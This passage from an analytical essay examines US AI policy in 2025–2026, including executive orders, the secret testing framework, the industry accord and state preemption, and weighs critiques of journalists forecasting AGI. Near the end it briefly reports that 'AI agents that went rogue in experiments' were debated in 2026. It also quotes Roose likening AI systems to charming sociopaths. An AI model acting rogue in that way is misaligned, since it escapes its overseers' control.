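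Buchanan, whom Klein had interviewed, and Ball repeated Klein's third claim in the same newspaper fourteen months later. They expected much better systems, but their argument relied on "immediate risks" from existing models rather than on a forecast of AGI. They proposed measures including tighter export controls on chips and mandatory safety audits for the most advanced models. Supporting mandatory audits was a bigger step for Ball than for Buchanan, because Ball had thought most AI regulation premature only the previous September.

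Pressure also came from Trump's own side. Eleven days after the essay, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with him, published *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood wrote that AI companies were withholding their best models from the public because the models were so good at hacking, and that new releases had become "national security events".

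Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, more than a week after cancelling an earlier version. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), a draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, but the final order asked for up to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the order as a response to the software weaknesses that models like Anthropic's Mythos were revealing. The most likely reason for the change is therefore what an existing model could do, and there is no good reason to credit the newspaper columns.

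The order created a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The order also set up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and agencies could find software flaws and distribute fixes. It gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand cybersecurity hiring. A few months earlier, Buchanan had complained about the firing of the NSA's chief AI officer, whom he called one of the best civil servants he had ever worked with.

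Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that CAISI, which Egan and colleagues had wanted in charge, got no role. According to a person familiar with the matter, officials told it to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked out the order. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists the head of CAISI's parent agency among the officials to consult. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the testers could still use CAISI's earlier evaluations. But the government had given other agencies the lead and narrowed the subject to hacking.

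*Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a sharp change of policy, while Axios thought the White House was putting off the problem. Both readings have some support. The administration had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" and now wanted to see models before the public did. But companies could still refuse, as they could in March 2025, and Biden's order had at least required them to report their tests.

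Outsiders could not check the result either. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the testing framework was finished, about on schedule. More than five weeks later it was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have a fair reason to hide the test questions, because companies could train their models on them, but that doesn't explain hiding the rest of the framework, including what happens to a model that does badly.

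On 29 September, Trump ordered that "Super Intelligence" replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and companies would in effect police themselves. Sacks presented this as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them,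 much as he had in Paris.

By then nobody could say that the White House was ignoring the possibility of very powerful AI, since it had just renamed the technology after it. The practical measures had advanced much less:

| Part of preparation | United States, March 2025 | United States, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary, by agreement with two labs | Voluntary, with up to 30 days' access and a secret framework |
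| Emergency plans | Voluntary playbook for cyberattacks | Voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws as well |
| Technical staff | More than a thousand recent hires, followed by cuts | An order to hire more cybersecurity staff |
| Lab security | Intelligence warnings, no binding federal standard | Companies' own controls and audits, under the accord |
| Help for workers | A study and advice to employers | Research and retraining recommended in the Action Plan |

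### States and Congress

The binding American rules came mainly from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services and protect whistleblowers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists California and New York among the states that have passed laws on such models.

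The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Pillsbury reports that the department then joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

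Supporters of a single federal law have a reasonable case, because small companies would struggle to follow dozens of different state laws. Egan and colleagues cite a count of up to 700 state AI bills proposed in 2024, although critics thought the count used a very broad definition of AI. National security is also a federal job, and a state emergency office is an odd place to report that a model can help build a weapon. But Egan and colleagues warn that overriding the states without a strong federal replacement would leave critical gaps.

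In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, senators were negotiating a tougher bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm), let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state laws. Neither Biden's 2023 order nor Trump's June 2026 order included a power to block a model's release.

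These were two of dozens of AI bills in Congress that month, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The length and scope of any override matter a lot for the columnists' timetable. A three-year override that began at the end of 2026 would last until the end of 2029, well past Klein's window and Mundie's deadline. If it overrode laws like SB 53 without replacing them, the country would have fewer binding rules in the years the columnists were worried about.

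## Criticism of whom the AGI story served

Some critics were less concerned with when AGI would arrive than with the effects of prominent people repeatedly saying it was close. They thought these claims helped AI companies raise money, made ordinary expertise look dispensable, provided an excuse for cutting the federal government, and drew attention away from a political emergency. These criticisms could be valid even if the forecast is right, because a true claim can still do harm, so they don't show that the forecast is wrong.

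### Money for the companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group that is highly critical of the industry, thinks the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for ever more computing power. Read made a similar point about journalists. Put together, their argument is:

1. AI companies need enormous investment, and investors are readier to supply it if they think AGI is close.
2. Journalists who write that AGI is close spread that belief.
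3. Therefore these journalists help the companies raise money, whether or not they mean to.

The first premise is well supported. The AI Now Institute cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ilya Sutskever's new startup was already worth $30 billion. It had no product on sale, so investors were paying for what it might one day build. In *Too Big to Fail*, the institute adds that the big AI companies have become so central to the stock indices that the whole market now depends on whether AI succeeds. That means anyone whose pension is in shares also gains from the story.

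Almost no evidence supports the second premise. The Journal published its report on 4 March 2025, the same day as Klein's interview, so Sutskever's investors were not acting on that interview. The $250 billion of planned infrastructure spending that Newton described also predated the columns.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at a related claim, that talk of AI causing human extinction increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. The researchers found no evidence that the warnings had caused this growth. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had attracted the money, which had then caused the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about such risks, but the point about ChatGPT is hard to dispute.

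There is no evidence that the March columns changed investment either. A researcher could check whether AI share prices jumped after each column, but it would be hard to separate out the effects of that month's news about tariffs and government cuts. People who invest billions in private AI companies also get their information directly from the companies. Any effect the columns had was probably too small to find.

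Read suggested a more plausible route in Columbia Journalism Review's *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025). Facebook's success depended on whether ordinary people signed up, and hardly at all on what the president thought of it. Whether AI replaces workers will depend much more on a small number of executives, politicians and investors, and journalists still have some influence over them. For example, a chief executive who reads that AGI is two years away might stop hiring, though Read didn't name one who had.

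He advised journalists that they could write that AI works, is powerful and may make money, but should stop saying that AGI is coming. "You become part of the industry when you do that," he said. That claim goes too far. Klein used the term AGI throughout his interview and still pressed Buchanan on why nobody had a plan. The labs were openly trying to build something they called AGI, and a reporter who avoided the term would have had trouble explaining what they were doing. The Times was also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so it had little reason to do the company favours.

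### What a motive can prove

A claim can benefit OpenAI and still be true. To conclude from this benefit that the claim is false, a critic needs another premise, such as that only people who profit from the claim believe it. Hinton and Bengio are counterexamples to that premise. AI Now doesn't rely on motive alone, because it also cites the AAAI survey in which most researchers doubted the industry's methods.

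People who doubt AI also have interests at stake. Camille Bromley, who interviewed Read, wondered whether journalists are reflexively skeptical of AI because they don't want it to replace them. Read agreed that many writers and illustrators, and some programmers, oppose it because it threatens their living. That may be a good reason to oppose AI, but it isn't a reason to think AI will fail, since a technology has to work at least a little to threaten people's livelihoods.

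AI Now argues that people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity have helped the industry as much as anyone, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed the fear that China will get them first. It sees the increasingly aggressive chip export controls as one result.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that scaring politicians would be a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. California's record gives some support to each side. In 2024 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which put legal duties on the companies whose leaders had given the warnings. Fear of AI has therefore brought the American labs both protection from Chinese rivals and new rules, and AI Now's account leaves out the rules.

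### Other aims and other experts

AI Now also objects that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". On this reasoning, if AGI will soon solve climate change, disease and bad government, building it should take priority over any other way of dealing with them. The institute points out that people who promised technical fixes in the past had to explain how these would work, but nobody has to explain how AGI will fix the climate because AGI is supposed to work that out. Its main example is Eric Schmidt's bet on AI over climate targets. His remark shows that an influential person reasons this way, but not that a government has dropped a climate policy because of it.

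The institute's complaint about expertise is stronger. The institute argues that once people accept AGI as the answer, those who build or understand AI start to count as experts on hospitals, schools and science, where they have little experience. One example it gives is a paper in Nature claiming that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists criticised the paper for failing to recognise systematic errors. That case didn't involve AGI, but it shows what can go wrong when nobody who knows the subject checks an AI's results.

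The columns fit this description rather well, since Klein's and Friedman's sources were nearly all people who build AI, study it or have made policy on it. A nurse could say much better than these sources what a hospital would have to change first, though not when AGI will arrive. The columnists wanted governments to prepare for that kind of change.

The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom made a similar argument in the Times on 29 March, four days after Friedman's column. The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted her piece as *The tech fantasy that powers AI is running on fumes* (2025). She called AI "mid tech", meaning that it modestly improves things people already do, for example by letting them write more emails. Economists have a similar term, "so-so" technologies, and her example was the self-checkout till, which is still worse at the job than a cashier.

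She then argued that AI is most useful to people who already know their field, because they can ask it the right questions and check its answers. A faster reading of a scan helps a patient only if a doctor can act on it. But AI is hyped as providing "expertise without experts". The investor Mark Cuban, for example, imagined a worker with "zero education" using AI to outperform a skilled one. She called AI a parasite that could starve its host, because employers and universities that believe the hype will train and hire fewer of the experts AI depends on.

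McMillan Cottom's evidence was online university courses. In the 2010s, enthusiasts said that one professor could teach tens of thousands of students this way. The courses faded, but universities had already cut their staff, and in most cases the experts haven't come back. She gave no figures for this, and universities have had other reasons to cut staff. Still, it is a good example of how a failed forecast can do lasting damage.

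The label "mid" no longer fits well, given what AI has since done in mathematics, but the argument about experts holds up better. Computers can now check some proofs without a mathematician, but most work can't be checked that way. METR's researchers needed their specialist knowledge to see that none of the tests models had designed for them were useful.

### DOGE and the end of the civil service

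The most serious charge is that belief in imminent AGI helped to justify the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's programme of cuts to federal agencies, which Elon Musk led at first. Henry Farrell made this charge in *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, two weeks after Klein's interview. He described a conversation, after Trump announced DOGE but before it had properly started, with someone who had no formal role in the project but was "very definitely DOGE adjacent". Farrell said that tearing out the government's ability to make decisions would be bad for the country. The other person replied, in slight paraphrase, that this didn't matter because we would have AGI by late 2026.

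Farrell thought that programmes like DOGE "follow naturally from the AGI-prepper framework". He quoted a prediction by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a national security official in Trump's first term, that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science by 2027. If so, he asked, why would anybody keep expensive agencies to fund human scientists?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the forecast alone, though. Somebody who expects AGI in two years could just as easily decide to keep every official until the machines have proved themselves, which is roughly what Klein told Tyler Cowen. Farrell supplied the missing premise the following year, in a paper with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. With it, the reasoning they attribute to DOGE's supporters is:

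1. The job of a bureaucracy is to carry out the leader's programme.
2. AGI is about to do that job faster and more obediently than civil servants do.
3. So the government can get rid of most civil servants now and lose very little.

Farrell and Shalizi found other people who reasoned this way. Hammond, a policy writer, wrote enthusiastically about "DOGEmaxing", which meant letting software "eat the state". Shortly before he joined the White House, Dean Ball predicted that managers would soon be able to say "jump" to millions of AI agents at once. He noted that Republicans were trying at the same time to give the president complete control of the executive branch. Ball was pointing out a coincidence more than recommending mass dismissals, and Farrell and Shalizi admit that his politics are more complicated than the passage suggests.

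Klein's reporting is the best independent support for Farrell. In an UnHerd essay, Feeney (2025) quotes Klein saying on a podcast that he had asked "a lot of people involved in the Trump administration" what DOGE was for. He was surprised how many of them connected it with AI. They told him that the government was too cumbersome to use the technology and "needs to be stripped down and rebuilt to take advantage of AI". AI Now, which cites the Buchanan interview for this idea, treats it as another case of AGI talk replacing an explanation of how things will improve. But Klein was reporting what officials had told him, not endorsing it.

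Other reports suggest only that DOGE wanted to use AI. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, February 2025) cited a Washington Post report that Musk's group was already running sensitive government data through AI programs to find things to cut. A team can do that with an ordinary chatbot, without having any opinion about AGI.

Feeney liked the AI explanation for DOGE's firings because the others fitted badly. Salaries are a very small part of federal spending, and Republicans were preparing a tax cut that would add almost $5 trillion to the deficit over nine years, so DOGE could hardly be about balancing the budget. Firing park rangers and weather researchers was an odd way to punish Trump's enemies, and firing the newest employees was an odd way to remove stale officials. But AGI doesn't explain firing the park rangers either, since much of their work is physical.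 New employees were also the easiest to dismiss, whatever the purpose, because they have weaker legal protection.

McMillan Cottom thought that AI can't settle whether a job is wasteful, because that is a matter of judgment, but that it can produce numbers to support a decision somebody has already made. "If Musk wants waste, AI can give him numbers," as she put it. Farrell thought people cut the government because they believed in AGI, while McMillan Cottom thought they wanted to cut it anyway and found AI a convenient excuse. Each account could be true of different people, but the columnists would bear some responsibility only under Farrell's, because people who wanted an excuse could have used a mediocre technology just as well.

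The columnists can't have inspired DOGE, because Trump announced it in November 2024 and it was dismissing people by February 2025, before any of the three March columns appeared. At most, the columns made its reasoning more respectable afterwards.

Farrell has since qualified his claim. He and Shalizi wrote that "we certainly can't blame AGI speculation alone" for the cuts, which had many overlapping causes. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on his blog Programmable Mutter, he added that he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading the manifestos of the technological far right. He also distinguished DOGE, which wanted civil servants to respond to the man at the top, from a superficially similar movement that wants to free them from pointless rules so that they can respond better to the public. Klein's proposals for the civil service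 mostly fit that movement.

This more careful version is believable. Farrell heard the argument from one unnamed person and Klein heard something close to it from several officials, but neither could tell how much it influenced the people who chose what to cut.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that replacing officials with AI would be a mistake even if the technology were very good. Officials constantly choose between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration had to weigh reviving the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help, and no calculation could determine how much of one was worth how much of the other. Much of the useful work in a bureaucracy also consists of colleagues adjusting to one another without orders from above.

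The first part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because human officials have no formula for such choices either. A system that met Buchanan's definition of AGI could presumably weigh the arguments about as well as they do. But that wouldn't settle who should have the power to decide, and dismissing the officials gives more of that power to whoever instructs the machines.

The DOGE supporter's deadline has now arrived. Whether or not anyone calls GPT-6 Astra AGI, the government has not found that it can do without its experts, and Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity was meant to bring in more.

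### Attention to the present

Karpf argued that the prospect of AGI drew people's limited attention away from present emergencies. He thought American institutions needed all the attention they could get in March 2025, with measles spreading, a weakened public health agency and a Justice Department turned against the president's enemies. He called looking towards AGI "an excuse to avert our eyes from the rolling catastrophes", because people who believe it will soon change everything feel free to wait. He wanted them to deal with the emergencies first and leave "the potential transformative futures to our future selves".

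The columns are weak evidence that the AGI story drew attention away from other problems. Klein acknowledged that there was "so much else going on in the world to cover", and he was asking Trump officials about the dismantling of the government at the same time. Karpf's advice to wait also assumes that people will have time to act later. If Klein's date is right, they won't have much, so we can't judge the effects of the forecast here without judging whether it is true.

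Since at least 2023, critics of AI have made a narrower version of the argument, that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

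The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, participants who read the frightening headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

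This is good evidence that a reader can worry about two things at once. It doesn't fully answer Karpf, who was worried about democracy and not about biased software. Survey respondents can also rate one concern highly without giving up another, whereas a legislator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly treats the result as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

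The evidence on governments is mostly a list of examples. Swoboda and colleagues note that Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models, and that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047. They conclude that the fear of distraction is largely unsupported, but allow for some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe. All their examples are from before the columns.

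Nobody appears to have measured whether the columns changed public opinion. A study could easily have tested this by giving one group of people Klein's introduction to read and another group something else, much as Hoes and Gilardi did. Without such a study, the only evidence is timing, and it doesn't suggest that they did. KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), which introduces a radio interview with Roose that October, dates the public's awakening to warnings about rogue AI to "the past month or so", a year and a half after the columns. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* lists data centres, AI agents that went rogue in experiments, and fear for jobs among the things people were arguing about in 2026. These are events and local grievances that people could learn about without reading a columnist.

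DOGE may have changed opinion more than any journalist did. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks it polarised the debate. In *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, he mentions surveys in which the American left had become more resistant to AI and more pessimistic about it than the right. Silver and Klein had wanted the left to take AI more seriously, and if Schneier is right, it did, in large part because of Musk.

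### The journalists' side

Klein anticipated some of these objections. Read's *The AI backlash backlash* quotes him telling doubters, "It's not web3. It's not vaporware." Web3 was the cryptocurrency industry's plan to rebuild the internet, which had collapsed a few years earlier after a great deal of excited coverage. Read wanted a prominent believer in AI to explain properly why AI's promise deserved more trust than web3's. Klein's short answer was that much of the technology already existed and worked, which does separate AI from web3.

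Roose attracted the harshest criticism. Defector's *Toward a Theory of Kevin Roose* mocks him for having promoted cryptocurrency and digital collectibles in the Times before he turned to AI, and says attention, web traffic and access to powerful people might tempt a journalist into such work. His record on cryptocurrency is a fair reason to read his forecasts carefully. The incentives prove little, since writers can also get attention and traffic by criticizing him.

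Roose has since done well from writing about AGI. He left the Times, and his book about the race to build superintelligence, *The AGI Chronicles*, became a bestseller in 2026. But he has hardly promoted the industry. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), an interview about what he learned from writing the book, he said that "we are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths".

Steven Levy, who has covered technology for decades, gave the fullest defence of this kind of reporting, although he wasn't one of the columnists. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that he didn't think AI was overhyped, and that he didn't need Anthropic's publicists to tell him language models mattered because anybody could see that by using them. When a company gives him access, he lets it tell its story, and then he talks to outsiders and critics. Klein's interview didn't meet that last standard, because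 Buchanan was his only guest. Marcus complained that the two never discussed the evidence that scaling was slowing down.

Each camp believed that it was the one being penalized for its opinions. Roose described a social penalty for taking AGI seriously. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, a reply to Newton, critics of AI wrote that they were often shut out of the conversation until a technology's harms became too obvious to ignore, and that some had damaged their careers by speaking up. The Times, at least, published both camps. Within six months of Klein's interview, it ran McMillan Cottom's column, Cade Metz's report on researchers who doubted that AGI was near, and Marcus's essay saying that the fever dream was over.
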